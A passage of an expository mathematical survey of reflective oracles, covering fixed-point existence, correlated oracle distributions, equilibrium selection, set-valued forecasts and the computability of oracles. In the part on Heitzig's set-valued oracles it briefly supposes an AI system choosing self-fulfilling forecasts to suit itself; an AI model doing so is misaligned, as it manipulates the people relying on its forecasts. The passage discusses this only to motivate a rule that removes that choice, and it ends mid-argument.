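Rupert McCallum first claimed a positive solution. In *All of Rupert's Comments + Replies*, he says that he had submitted it to the journal *Geometry and Topology*. He then withdrew the main claim after Alex Mennen pointed out a problem. The later forum post *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere* announced a negative answer. The proof is in the preprint *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere* (McCallum, 2020), which claims that standard set theory, including the axiom of choice, proves that no space A has a continuous surjection onto [0, 1]ᴬ, and that a modified version with two topologies is possible.

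The one-paragraph negative proof assumes that a suitable A exists and restricts attention to a collection S of real numbers that is closed under computation but too small for Brouwer's theorem to hold in general. It then needs a continuous function h from [0, 1] to itself, coded in S, with no fixed point in S. Such a function would contradict Lawvere's theorem, whose proof constructs a fixed point.

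This step appears to fail, because no such h exists in one dimension. If a rational number is a fixed point of h, it belongs to S. If no rational number is a fixed point, a program with the code for h can determine whether h(q) is above or below q at each rational q, so it can find a fixed point in S by repeatedly halving the interval. V. P. Orevkov's counterexample, which shows that Brouwer's theorem is non-constructive, uses a square, and the preprint doesn't explain how to get from the square to the interval.

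For the positive claim, McCallum uses the set of all bit strings of length ω₁, the first uncountable ordinal. A″ is this set with the product topology, and A′ is the same set with more open sets. He claims that there is a continuous surjection g from A′ to the functions from A″ to X, for a class of spaces X that includes [0, 1]. His generalization of Lawvere's theorem also requires the diagonal function x ↦ g(x)(x) to be continuous on A″.

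The argument that ruled out bit streams also shows that no such g exists for X = [0, 1]. A″ is compact, so finitely many bits determine the diagonal to within 1/2, and we can again build a continuous function that never equals it. McCallum's construction instead checks the set of x for which g(x) takes a value in a given open set at any point, but this doesn't show that the diagonal is continuous.

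Higuchi describes the preprint's results and their extra conditions but does not reproduce the proofs. Because the proof of the negative answer has a gap and no independent confirmation is known, Garrabrant's problem should be regarded as open.

### A universe with countably many reals

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own logic, in which the natural numbers have the property that Garrabrant wanted. They map onto the functions from the natural numbers to [0, 1], so Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's inside this universe. They also map onto the real numbers. The law of excluded middle and the axiom of countable choice both fail there.

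The construction uses Joseph Miller's sequence μ of numbers in [0, 1]. Programs read μ through approximations, and many different sets of approximations represent the same sequence. Cantor's method finds a number missing from μ by repeatedly choosing which part of an interval to keep. Near a boundary, the choice can depend on the representation, so the resulting number can too. Miller constructed μ to contain every number that a program computes identically from all representations of μ.

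Like a reflective oracle, μ is a fixed point in a countable product of intervals. For any sequence a, let Jₙ(a) be the smallest interval that contains every value consistent with what the n-th program computes from representations of a. An acceptable response to a is any sequence whose n-th entry lies in Jₙ(a) for every n. The acceptable responses to a form a non-empty convex set, and the map from sequences to their sets of responses has a closed graph, so a generalization of Kakutani's theorem gives a sequence μ that is an acceptable response to itself. If the n-th program computes the same number from every representation of μ, then Jₙ(μ) contains only that number, which is therefore the n-th entry of μ. Otherwise the entry may be any number in the interval, much as a reflective oracle may give any forecast for a machine that never halts.

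Bauer and Hanson prove that no function from the reals to the reals in this universe has a jump. Whether every such function is continuous remains open.

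## Many oracles, and how one is selected

The existence theorem guarantees at least one reflective oracle, but there are uncountably many, and they can make the same players behave differently. In the coordination game, for example, the players' probabilities of heads can be (0, 0), (1, 1) or (1/2, 1/2), depending on the oracle.

An oracle makes this choice separately for each pair of programs. If we add an idle instruction to both players' code, we get two new programs that play the same game but make different queries. The queries of the old and new pairs together form a closed set, so by the corollary on closed sets, some full reflective oracle makes the old pair play heads and the new pair play tails. Adding more idle instructions gives infinitely many copies of the game, and however we assign heads or tails to the copies, some reflective oracle produces that assignment. So an oracle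 need not select equilibria by a rule that depends only on the payoffs.

A mixture of two reflective oracles need not be reflective. In the coordination game, suppose we mix an oracle that produces (0, 0) with one that produces (1, 1), in the proportions 3 to 1. Each player then plays heads with probability 1/4. Given those probabilities, a reflective oracle would always answer 0 to both players' queries, but the mixture answers 1 a quarter of the time. The players would always match under either original oracle, but under the mixture they match with probability only 1/16 + 9/16 = 5/8, because the calls are independent. Either player could raise this to 3/4 by always playing tails.

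If a single random draw chose the oracle for both players, their choices would be correlated and they would always match.

### Drawing all the answers at once

In *A Correlated Analogue of Reflective Oracles*, Jessica Taylor keeps the correlation between answers by sampling them all jointly. Here an oracle O is a table that gives one definite answer O(M) for each machine M in a finite set of machines that provably halt. An oracle distribution D is a probability distribution over such tables.

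A machine in this setting outputs a query instead of calling the oracle. The query is a list of functions q₁, …, qₗ, each assigning a real number to every table. An answer i is correct under D if qᵢ has the highest expected value. Threshold questions fit this format. If K answers 0 or 1, we can ask whether it answers 1 with probability greater than p by comparing the function O(K) with the constant p.

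An oracle distribution D is reflective if it satisfies the following condition for every machine M and every answer a that M receives with positive probability:

a is a correct answer to M's query under D conditioned on O(M) = a.

In the coordination game, suppose each player's machine queries the oracle for the action with the higher expected payoff. Let D give both players heads with probability 1/4 and both tails with probability 3/4. Each player still plays heads with probability 1/4, but now, if player 1's answer is heads, player 2's is also heads, so heads is the correct answer for player 1. The same reasoning works for tails and for player 2, so D is reflective.

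Taylor also requires that M's query not depend on O(M). Otherwise, a machine could make a query whose correct answer is the opposite of O(M). Conditioning on either answer would then make the other one correct, so no distribution would be reflective. Machines may still depend on themselves through other machines, as in matching pennies.

The conditioning also rules out an outcome that the correlated oracle in the *MIRIx Stanford report* allows, in which two matching-pennies players match every time. Under Taylor's condition, player 2 would have to switch, because an answer of heads reveals that player 1 also has heads. Write HT for the probability that player 1 plays heads and player 2 plays tails, and similarly for the other pairs. The four conditions for matching pennies are then

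HH ≥ HT ≥ TT ≥ TH ≥ HH.

All four probabilities must therefore be 1/4, as they are in the Nash equilibrium.

### Existence and convexity

**Theorem (Taylor).** A reflective oracle distribution exists.

*Proof.* Consider only distributions that draw each machine's answer independently. Map each such distribution to the set of independent distributions that give positive probability only to answers that are correct under the original one. A correct answer always exists, mixtures of correct answers are allowed, and the graph is closed because expected values vary continuously. Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point D. Under D, conditioning on O(M) = a does not change the distribution of the other answers, and M's query depends only on those. Every answer with positive probability therefore remains correct after conditioning. ∎

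**Theorem (Taylor).** The set of reflective oracle distributions is convex.

*Proof.* Let D be a mixture of two reflective distributions, D₀ and D₁, and suppose D gives M the answer a with positive probability. If only one of D₀ and D₁ can produce this answer, conditioning D on it gives the same result as conditioning that one, so a is correct. If both can produce it, the conditioned D is a mixture of the conditioned D₀ and the conditioned D₁. The answer a is correct under both. It is therefore correct under their mixture, because expected values in a mixture are weighted averages. ∎

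The weights in this last mixture can differ from the original ones. In the 3-to-1 mixture for the coordination game, an answer of heads can come only from the distribution in which both players choose heads, so that answer raises the distribution's weight from 1/4 to 1.

These distributions correspond to correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a list of actions from a known distribution and privately tells each player their own action. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying, given what their own instruction reveals about the others' actions. This condition is the same as Taylor's if each Mᵢ encodes the question of which action maximizes player i's expected payoff against the other machines' answers.

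Correlated equilibria include all mixtures of Nash equilibria, and often other distributions too. In the coordination game, for example, giving HH, HT and TT probability 1/3 each is a correlated equilibrium. If player 1 gets heads, player 2 is equally likely to play either action, so player 1 gains nothing by switching. If player 1 gets tails, player 2 also has tails, so tails is player 1's best action. The same reasoning applies to player 2 with heads and tails exchanged. This distribution is not a mixture of the game's three Nash equilibria, because the only one that ever gives HT gives TH equally often, and here TH has probability zero.

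Taylor's theorems cover finitely many halting machines. She expects that the definition could extend, with some complications, to infinite sets and to machines that may not halt. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* adapts the idea to evidential decision theory, using oracles that compare conditional probabilities to design an agent that always takes a $10 bill over a $5 bill. This is difficult because an agent that is certain to take the $5 has no well-defined expectation about what would follow from taking the $10.

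### How the equilibrium changes with the game

Taylor's reason for wanting a convex set is that a small change in a game can force a large change in its Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player in the coordination game receives 1 for a match, plus a bonus θ for playing heads. (We can rescale the payoffs afterwards.)

- If θ is above 1, heads is always better, so the only equilibrium is (1, 1).
- If θ is below −1, tails is always better, so the only equilibrium is (0, 0).
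- If θ is strictly between −1 and 1, both of these are equilibria, and so is the profile in which each player plays heads with probability (1 − θ)/2.

As θ rises, a rule that selects one equilibrium for each θ must start at (0, 0) and end at (1, 1). The mixed equilibria connect these two profiles in the wrong direction, with the probability of heads falling from 1 to 0 as θ rises from −1 to 1, so the rule must jump at some value of θ.

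With correlated equilibria, the change can be gradual. For θ between −1 and 1, suppose both players are told to play heads with probability (1 + θ)/2 and both are told to play tails otherwise. A player told to play heads receives 1 + θ by obeying and 0 by switching, while a player told to play tails receives 1 by obeying and θ by switching. Neither gains by switching, and the distribution moves continuously from always tails to always heads as θ increases.

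Taylor proves a general result of this kind. A Kakutani map is a correspondence with non-empty convex values and a closed graph. Let θ now be a list of k real parameters, and let each machine output a query that depends continuously on θ. Let K(θ) be the set of oracle distributions reflective for these queries.

**Theorem (Taylor).** K is a Kakutani map.

*Proof.* The two earlier theorems show that K(θ) is non-empty and convex, so only the closed graph remains.

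1. Suppose θₙ converges to θ and Dₙ converges to D, with each Dₙ in K(θₙ). Choose any machine M and any answer a that M receives with positive probability under D.
2. From some n onward, the probability of this answer under Dₙ is above a fixed positive number. The distributions Dₙ conditioned on O(M) = a therefore converge to D conditioned on O(M) = a. Without this lower bound, conditioning would divide by numbers that tend to 0, and the results might not converge.
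3. Since Dₙ is reflective, the expected value of qₐ − qᵢ at θₙ is at least 0 under the conditioned Dₙ, for every alternative answer i. This expected value varies continuously with the parameters and the distribution, so it is also at least 0 in the limit.
4. The answer a is therefore correct at θ under D conditioned on O(M) = a. This holds for every M and a, so D belongs to K(θ). ∎

The correspondence from games to Nash equilibria also has non-empty values and a closed graph, so convexity is the only new property. Convexity does not guarantee a continuous selection. For example, a single player who receives θ for heads and 0 for tails must switch abruptly from tails to heads as θ rises past 0. Every mixture is optimal at θ = 0, so the graph has a vertical segment there instead of a gap.

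This helps when the equilibrium depends partly on the players' policies. Suppose a player's policy θ lies in a compact convex set, and the player revises it in response to the oracle distribution D by a Kakutani map R. Then the correspondence that sends (θ, D) to R(D) × K(θ) is also a Kakutani map, so Kakutani's theorem gives a policy θ and an oracle distribution D with θ ∈ R(D) and D ∈ K(θ). This argument would fail if K(θ) were the set of Nash equilibria, because that set need not be convex.

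A player who wants the best policy must also predict what would happen under policies it does not adopt, and K(θ) usually contains many distributions. In the plain coordination game, the player's chance of winning under these distributions can be anything from 1/2 to 1. The player therefore needs a further belief about which distribution would occur. If it then picks the best policy, the resulting R may not have convex values. Taylor claims only that her theorem might make this kind of reasoning possible.

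### What the players have to share

Classical game theory often assumes that the equilibrium is common knowledge, meaning that all players know it, know that the others know it, and so on. A shared oracle replaces this assumption. All players get their forecasts from its answers, so none of them has to reason about what the others believe.

For correlated equilibria, the corresponding assumption is a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probability distribution. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos note that the correlated equilibrium distributions form a closed convex set when players share a prior and process their information without mistakes. In Taylor's construction, the oracle distribution is the common prior, and each machine's answer is its private information.

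Each player can have a separate oracle, provided that both oracles are reflective for machines that use either one. Each player's oracle then answers correctly about the other player's behaviour, so their strategies are best responses to each other and form a Nash equilibrium. The earlier failure, in which one player expected heads and the other expected tails, can happen only if each oracle is reflective only for the machines that use it. When both oracles are reflective for both sets of machines, they must together form a solution to a single fixed-point problem, so the players still depend on a common solution.

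The choice of oracle therefore determines which equilibrium the players reach. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails. Each receives 1 if both choose tails, 0.1 if both choose heads, and nothing if their choices differ. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, so there is one that makes both players choose heads. Each player then correctly predicts the other and maximizes its own payoff given that prediction, but receives a tenth of what it would have if both had chosen tails. The definition of a reflective oracle gives no reason to prefer an oracle that leads both players to choose tails.

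Extra conditions can remove some oracles. The *MIRIx Stanford report* suggests borrowing from trembling-hand perfection, which keeps an equilibrium only if it is a limit of equilibria in games where players sometimes act by mistake. If a match on heads paid nothing, this test would reject the heads equilibrium, because tails would be better whenever the other player might play tails. With a payoff of 0.1, heads passes the test because it remains better when mistakes are rare. *Cooperative oracles introduction* proposes selecting something like a Pareto optimum, which would favour tails in this game.

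Neither method selects a single equilibrium in the plain coordination game. All three equilibria pass the trembling-hand test, and neither (0, 0) nor (1, 1) is better than the other. A rule that ignores the names of the actions must treat heads and tails alike, so it would select (1/2, 1/2), the worst of the three. An oracle distribution can treat the actions alike without this loss by giving both players heads half the time and both players tails the other half.

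Wyeth and colleagues accept much of the objection. They see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player, whose strategy is private, to play any Nash equilibrium. For example, a player of rock, paper, scissors who has seen the opponent usually choose rock might sensibly choose paper instead of randomizing. They prove that players can learn to approximate an equilibrium over many rounds, but the proof assumes that the players' beliefs cover strategies computed with a common oracle. They call the common-oracle assumption critical and find it hard to justify for human players.

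They nevertheless offer partial defences. People should expect others to have roughly as much computing power as they do, and because that power is limited, their reasoning about one another must stop somewhere. A reflective oracle is one possible model of how it stops. This argument explains why players might settle on a forecast, but not why different players would settle on the same one.

The assumption is more natural for a single agent that predicts both its own future actions and its environment, because the same agent holds both sets of beliefs. Wyeth and colleagues expect their convergence results to hold here even if the environment does not use the oracle, as long as the agent considers that environment possible.

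They also suggest, more speculatively, that a shared oracle may suit partly cooperative systems, such as members of a common culture or subagents within one mind. A culture can supply conventions for familiar situations, such as which side of the road to drive on. But a reflective oracle provides a convention for every game its machines can play, including new ones, so the comparison only partly supports the assumption of a shared oracle. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether reflective oracles are the only natural way, or even a central one, to give players consistent beliefs about each other.

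### Reporting a set of forecasts

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) takes another approach to a similar problem, in which an oracle's forecasts influence the events they describe. For example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors also read the answer. Announcing 0.1 makes the true probability 0.1, and likewise for 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig worries that an AI system answering such questions could learn to pick whichever answer suited it, and proposes a rule that leaves it no choice of answer.

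The oracle reports a set C of probabilities. Let f(C) be the probability of success after it announces C, and let f(∅) be the probability if it declines to answer. Readers may narrow C down to any part of it and act on that, so Heitzig requires

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The report must contain exactly the values that can result from narrowing it down. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C would not be enough. The sets {0.1} and {0.9} both meet that requirement but have no element in common, so there would be no smallest answer to report.

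Let F(C) be the set on the right-hand side. A larger C has more subsets, so enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), which means that F preserves order. The subsets of [0, 1], ordered by inclusion, form a complete lattice: every family of them has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any order-preserving map on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, and Heitzig's oracle reports the least fixed point of F. The theorem doesn't require continuity or convexity, and it identifies a particular fixed point, whereas Kakutani's theorem guarantees only that one exists.

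In Heitzig's worked version of the startup example, f(∅) is 0.4. Applying F repeatedly, starting from the empty set, adds 0.4, then values near 0.31 and 0.27, and continues down towards 0.1. The least fixed point consists of the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 and some scattered points above it. It does not contain 0.8 or 0.9, although both are self-consistent. Heitzig also describes a variant that must include every self-consistent single forecast. In this example, the result is the whole interval from 0.10 to 0.90.

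The same method applies to the coordination game if the oracle announces an interval for the probability that each player plays heads. We assume that the players' reaction to an interval always lies within the range of their reactions to its individual members. If the players would choose heads with probability 0.4 without an announcement, the iteration starts at 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would make both play tails, so the iteration extends the interval to include 0 and stops at [0, 0.4]. Both players then choose tails. If they started at 0.6, the oracle would announce [0.6, 1] and both would choose heads.

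The selection depends on what the players would do without the oracle, and the payoffs do not determine what they would do. The even-handed variant must include both 0 and 1, so it returns [0, 1]. Neither player can tell from this whether heads or tails is better.

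## How far an oracle can be computed

The existence proof does not show how to find a reflective oracle. For a finite set of queries, a program can find suitable answers by solving for a Nash equilibrium. No program can compute a full reflective oracle to a chosen accuracy, but a program can produce guesses that converge to one.

### A game whose equilibria are oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues turn a finite set R of queries (M₁, p₁), …, (Mₙ, pₙ) into a game. The set must be closed, meaning that its machines call the oracle only on queries in R. It must also be bounded, meaning that for some number B, no machine in R makes more than B oracle calls, whatever answers it receives.

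**Theorem.** For every finite, closed, bounded set R of n queries, there is a game with n(2B + 1) players, each with two actions, in which every Nash equilibrium gives answer probabilities that are reflective on R.

Let xᵢ be the probability that the oracle answers 1 to (Mᵢ, pᵢ). Separate calls are independent, so the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1 is a polynomial in x₁, …, xₙ. It is a sum of terms such as c · x₁²x₃, in which no variable has a power above B. The game has three kinds of players:

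- There are n main players. The probability sᵢ that main player i plays 1 serves as xᵢ.
- Each main player has B copies, which stand in for separate oracle calls.
- Each copy has an auxiliary player, which makes the copy mix its actions as the main player does.

The game needs copies because players choose independently, so a single player's probability enters an expected payoff only to the first power. A term like x₁² therefore requires two players who each play 1 with probability x₁. Copies also let a main player respond to its own probability, which it must do if its machine queries the oracle about itself.

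Main player i receives pᵢ for action 0. For action 1, it receives the sum of the coefficients c of all terms whose copies all play 1. The term c · x₁²x₃, for example, has two copies of player 1 and one of player 3. If all copies mix as their originals do, the expected payoff of action 1 equals the probability that Mᵢ outputs 1. Player i must therefore play 1 if this probability is above pᵢ and 0 if it is below, as reflectivity requires.

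Each copy plays a variant of matching pennies with its auxiliary player. The copy receives 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. The auxiliary player receives 1 if its action matches the main player's but the copy's does not, and 0 otherwise.

**Lemma.** At every equilibrium, a copy plays 1 with the same probability as its main player.

*Proof.* Let s be the main player's probability of playing 1, and g the copy's. The auxiliary player expects s(1 − g) from action 1 and (1 − s)g from action 0, a difference of s − g. If g were below s, the auxiliary player would play 1 and the copy would match it, so g would be 1, which is not below s. If g were above s, both would play 0, so g would be 0, which is not above s. Therefore g = s. ∎

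Conversely, any answers that are reflective on R give an equilibrium. The main players and their copies use the probabilities in those answers, and every auxiliary player flips a fair coin. No player can then gain by switching.

### The liar machine as a three-player game

The liar machine makes one call, on the query (M, 1/2), and outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. With n = 1 and B = 1, the game has three players. The main player receives 1/2 for action 0. For action 1, it receives 1 if the copy plays 0 and nothing if the copy plays 1.

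| Main | Copy | Auxiliary | Main's payoff | Copy's payoff | Auxiliary's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

By the lemma, the main player and the copy play 1 with the same probability s. The main player's expected payoff is 1 − s from action 1 and 1/2 from action 0. If s were below 1/2, it would always play 1, and if s were above 1/2, it would always play 0. Both cases contradict the assumption about s, so s = 1/2. The copy is willing to mix only if the auxiliary player also plays each action half the time, so the game has a single equilibrium.

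The liar that calls the oracle twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are 0 gives a game with five players. The liar's polynomial is (1 − x)² = 1 − 2x + x². For action 1, the main player receives 1 if both copies play 0, −1 if only the first plays 1, 1 if only the second does, and 0 if both do. In equilibrium, the main player plays 1 with probability 1 − 1/√2, so a game with whole-number payoffs and a threshold of 1/2 can have no rational solutions.

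### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Every two-player game with rational payoffs has a rational solution, because the equilibrium conditions are linear once we know which actions each player uses. With three or more players, each player's expected payoff involves products of the other players' probabilities, so the conditions are polynomial, and some games have only irrational solutions.

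A program can still describe an exact solution by giving polynomials that have the answers as roots. If every machine in R stops within a fixed number of steps, the coefficients are rational, and Alfred Tarski's method for solving polynomial equations and inequalities applies. Without such a limit, a machine may flip coins for an unlimited time between calls, so the program may only be able to approximate the coefficients.

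Complexity theorists use one class of problems for approximate equilibria and another for exact ones. The class for approximate equilibria is PPAD, which Christos Papadimitriou defined in 1994. It contains search problems that reduce to finding the end of a path. Given one endpoint in a huge network of paths described by a short program, the task is to find another. In 2006, Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou showed that finding an approximate equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a given ε by switching strategies, is as hard as any problem in PPAD. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended the result to two-player games. Nobody knows a fast algorithm for these problems.

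Kousha Etessami and Mihalis Yannakakis introduced the class FIXP in 2007. It contains problems of finding an exact fixed point of a function built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. They showed that finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players is as hard as any problem in FIXP. An approximate equilibrium can be far from every exact one, and even finding a point near an exact equilibrium appears harder than PPAD problems. A fast method for doing so would also quickly determine which of two sums of square roots is larger, and whether that can be done quickly is a long-standing open problem.

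If the players use only actions within ε of the best, the resulting oracle answers correctly whenever a machine's output probability differs from the threshold by more than a small margin, which shrinks with ε. When the probability is within that margin, its answers may be far from those of any reflective oracle.

The game can also be very large. Ten queries with three calls each give 70 players and 2⁷⁰ (about 10²¹) possible lists of actions, so a program would have to work with the polynomials instead of writing out the payoff table.

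### Why no program computes a full oracle

Suppose a program could compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle O to any chosen accuracy. Let M be the ordinary machine that uses this program to estimate O's answer probability for (M, 1/2) to within 1/3. M outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise.

M flips no coins and makes no oracle calls, so it always outputs the same bit b, and O must answer b with probability 1. The estimate is then within 1/3 of b, so M outputs 1 − b, contradicting the fact that it outputs b. The original liar machine receives only a random answer from O, whereas M would compute an estimate of the probability behind that answer.

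Wyeth and colleagues distinguish several levels of computability, and each level in this table includes the ones above it.

| Level | What a program can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimable | Approximate the value to any chosen accuracy | 1 − 1/√2 |
| Lower semicomputable | Produce rising estimates that converge to the value | The probability that an ordinary machine outputs 1 |
| Limit-computable | Produce estimates that converge to the value, with no known bound on the error | The answers of some reflective oracles |

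### A search that converges to an oracle

Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains the same construction. The construction's program lists all queries as q₁, q₂, q₃, …, then searches through finite tables of approximate answers. A table at level k gives each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so each level has finitely many tables.

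1. **Run the machines briefly.** With a table at level k, run each machine for at most k steps. If the machine makes a query with table entry v, it receives 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ and 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ, where negative numbers count as 0. Otherwise the run stops without output. It also stops if the machine makes a query beyond the k-th.
2. **Test the table.** For each of the first k queries (M, p), the entry must be 1 if the brief run outputs 1 with probability above p. It must be 0 if the brief run outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. A program can check this exactly, because there are finitely many runs of k steps.
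3. **Extend the table.** Look for a table at level k + 1 that passes the test and changes each existing entry by at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹.
4. **Go back when necessary.** If no such table exists, return to the previous level and try another table there.

The changes after level k add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵏ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵏ. Step 1 subtracts 2⁻ᵏ from both answer probabilities, so the brief run never overestimates how often the machine outputs 0 or 1 with the final oracle. Wyeth and colleagues also subtract 2⁻ᵏ. Leike and colleagues subtract only half as much, which is too little to support their claim that the estimates never fall from one level to the next. With 2⁻ᵏ the claim holds, and the rest of their argument is unchanged.

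The search can always find a table that passes at every level, because rounding any reflective oracle's answers at level k to the nearest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ produces one. If a brief run with the rounded table outputs 1 with probability above p, the machine also does so with the oracle. The oracle's answer is therefore 1, and rounding doesn't change it. The same argument applies to 0. Each level has finitely many tables, so the search returns to it only finitely many times before settling on one.

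The limit oracle is reflective. Suppose that M, run with this oracle, outputs 1 with probability above p. The estimates from the brief runs rise toward this probability, so they exceed p from some level onward. Every later table then has the entry 1 for (M, p), and so does the limit. The same argument works for the answer 0.

Suppose the liar machine M takes three steps to halt, and consider only the query (M, 1/2). From level 3 onward, the entries that pass are 1/2 − 2⁻ᵏ, 1/2 and 1/2 + 2⁻ᵏ at level k. The search might choose 0 at levels 1 and 2, where M has not had time to output anything. At level 3 it can raise the entry only to 1/8, but the passing entries are 3/8, 1/2 and 5/8, so it returns to level 2 and tries 1/4. It can then continue with 3/8, 7/16, 15/32 and so on, which converge to 1/2.

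Once the search settles on a table at level k, the table's entries are within 2⁻ᵏ of their final values. But the program cannot detect when the search has settled, because a machine may run for any number of steps before producing the output that rules out the current table.

Leike and colleagues describe this as a constructive proof that reflective oracles exist. However, their argument that the search never runs out starts from a reflective oracle taken from the fixed-point theorem. The argument could use the finite games instead. For each k, we can stop every machine after k steps or at its first query beyond the k-th, and count an unfinished run as output 0. The first k queries then form a finite, closed, bounded set. An equilibrium of the corresponding game gives answers whose rounded tables pass the tests at levels 1 to k. Passing sequences of every finite length therefore exist, and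 because each table has finitely many extensions, an infinite passing sequence exists too.

### One cutoff and more than two outputs

The search may converge to an oracle of the looser kind, which can randomize at many thresholds for a machine that may never halt. Wyeth and colleagues add tests that force a single cutoff for each output and make the cutoffs add up to 1. Their tables have an entry for each output as well as each query. For every machine and input, a table must also meet these conditions:

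- For each output, the entries never increase as the threshold rises.
- For each output, at most one threshold has an entry other than 0 or 1.
- The highest thresholds with entry 1, one for each output, add up to at most 1. If an output has no such threshold yet, it counts as 0.
- The lowest thresholds with entry 0, one for each output, add up to at least 1. If an output has no such threshold yet, it counts as 1.

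Suppose a machine has possible outputs a, b and c, and the highest threshold with entry 1 is 1/2 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/4 for c. These add up to 5/4, so the table fails even if the machine has not output anything yet.

Rounded tables from a step reflective oracle still pass, because the oracle's cutoffs lie between these thresholds and add up to 1. As more thresholds enter the list, the highest threshold with entry 1 and the lowest with entry 0 converge to the cutoff for each output. These cutoffs must add up to 1, so the limit is a step reflective oracle. The proof works for any finite set of outputs.

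### Discarding candidates one by one

Both searches work because a program can eventually detect any candidate that fails. In the existence proof, some rules for a fixed point (query, eval) require that eval(M) = eval(N). If the two values differ, close enough approximations will show it. A query rule fails only if eval(M) > p while query(M, p) < 1, or eval(M) < p while query(M, p) > 0. These inequalities are strict, so approximations can confirm them too.

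A program can therefore list regions of the oracle space, each defined by restricting finitely many entries, in which every candidate breaks a rule. The candidates outside all these regions are exactly the fixed points. A set whose complement a program can list in this way is called effectively closed.

The program uses this list to search for a fixed point. It first divides the oracle space into finitely many closed blocks. If a block contains no fixed point, then by compactness finitely many of the listed regions cover it, so the program eventually discards it. At least one block contains a fixed point and is never discarded. The program works in the first block it has not discarded, divides that block further, and repeats the process. Its choice at each stage changes only finitely many times, so the chosen blocks converge to a fixed point.

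The set of fixed points here is effectively closed but contains no computable point. *Bad oracles in higher computability and randomness* (2019) states that an oracle can compute a point in any non-empty effectively closed set exactly when it can compute a complete and consistent extension of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers. According to *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, this is equivalent to being able to fill in the missing values of every program that outputs 0 or 1 or never halts, which is what a consistent guessing oracle does. Every halting oracle can do this, as can some oracles that cannot solve the halting problem.

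A consistent guessing oracle is therefore enough to compute the answer probabilities of some reflective oracle. Conversely, a full table of any reflective oracle's answer probabilities solves the consistent guessing problem. For each program, an algorithm can look up the query with threshold 1/2, estimate the entry to within 1/3, and round the estimate to 0 or 1. If the program halts, the entry is exactly 0 or 1, so the rounded estimate matches the program's output.

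### Limit-computable oracles and the halting problem

A limit-computable reflective oracle O cannot solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine with O could decide, with probability above 1/2 of being right, whether any ordinary program halts. A query about this machine with threshold 1/2 would then always give the right answer, so other machines could use O as a halting oracle. O's answer probabilities are limits of computable sequences of guesses, and a halting oracle can determine whether such a sequence will ever again change by more than a given amount, so it can compute these probabilities to any accuracy. A machine with O could then estimate O's answer about itself and output the opposite, giving the same contradiction as before.

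Leike and colleagues use this argument to show that no single machine solves the halting problem with every reflective oracle. An oracle may answer either way about a program that never halts, so its answer doesn't reveal whether the program halts. They note that the result may seem surprising, since the oracle gives definite answers about what machines output.

Some reflective oracles can solve the halting problem, because every function from the natural numbers to [0, 1] is on some oracle's list, so these oracles are not limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues give a more general argument, based on the fact that every probability measure over sequences is computable from some reflective oracle. There are uncountably many measures, and only countably many machines can use each oracle, so it takes uncountably many oracles to cover all the measures. Only countably many programs could approximate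 an oracle, so some of these oracles are not limit-computable.

If O is limit-computable, machines with O can compute every estimable measure, and every measure they compute has limit-computable forecasts. Wyeth and colleagues note that a diagonal argument gives a measure that is computable with O but not estimable. Machines with O also can't compute every measure with limit-computable forecasts. For example, they can't compute the measure that gives probability 1 to the sequence recording which programs halt, since a machine that computed it would solve the halting problem.

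Kusum points out that in ordinary prediction theory, too, the forecasts of the best predictor for semimeasures are in general only limit-computable. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the strategies that players compute with it, including strategies for learning about each other.

A standard argument about effectively closed sets suggests an answer to the question that Wyeth and colleagues leave open: only the estimable measures are computable from every reflective oracle. Let μ be a measure that is not estimable, and list all programs that might compute μ from an oracle's table of answers and forecasts, written out in digits. Start with the set of all fixed points. For each program in turn, shrink the set to a smaller non-empty, effectively closed set on which that program fails:

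- If the program gives a wrong value for some table, it has read only finitely many digits, so keep the tables that share those digits.
- If it never answers some request for some table, keep all the tables for which it never answers that request.
- If neither happens, the program computes μ from every table in the set. An ordinary program could then estimate μ by running it on all tables not yet discarded until the results agree closely enough. Compactness guarantees that they eventually do, so μ would be estimable after all.

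By compactness, at least one table belongs to all the sets, and no program can compute μ from that table. A machine using the corresponding reflective oracle cannot compute μ either, because the machine's forecasts are computable from the table.

### Oracles for machines with limited time

Alex Appel's post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes computable oracles that answer only about machines with a bounded running time. The obvious definition fails. Under that definition, a query consists of a machine, a number n as its input, an output and a threshold, and the oracle must be correct whenever the machine's running time is polynomial in n. For any ordinary program A, a machine that receives n could simulate A for n steps and, if A had not halted, query the oracle about itself with the input 2ⁿ.

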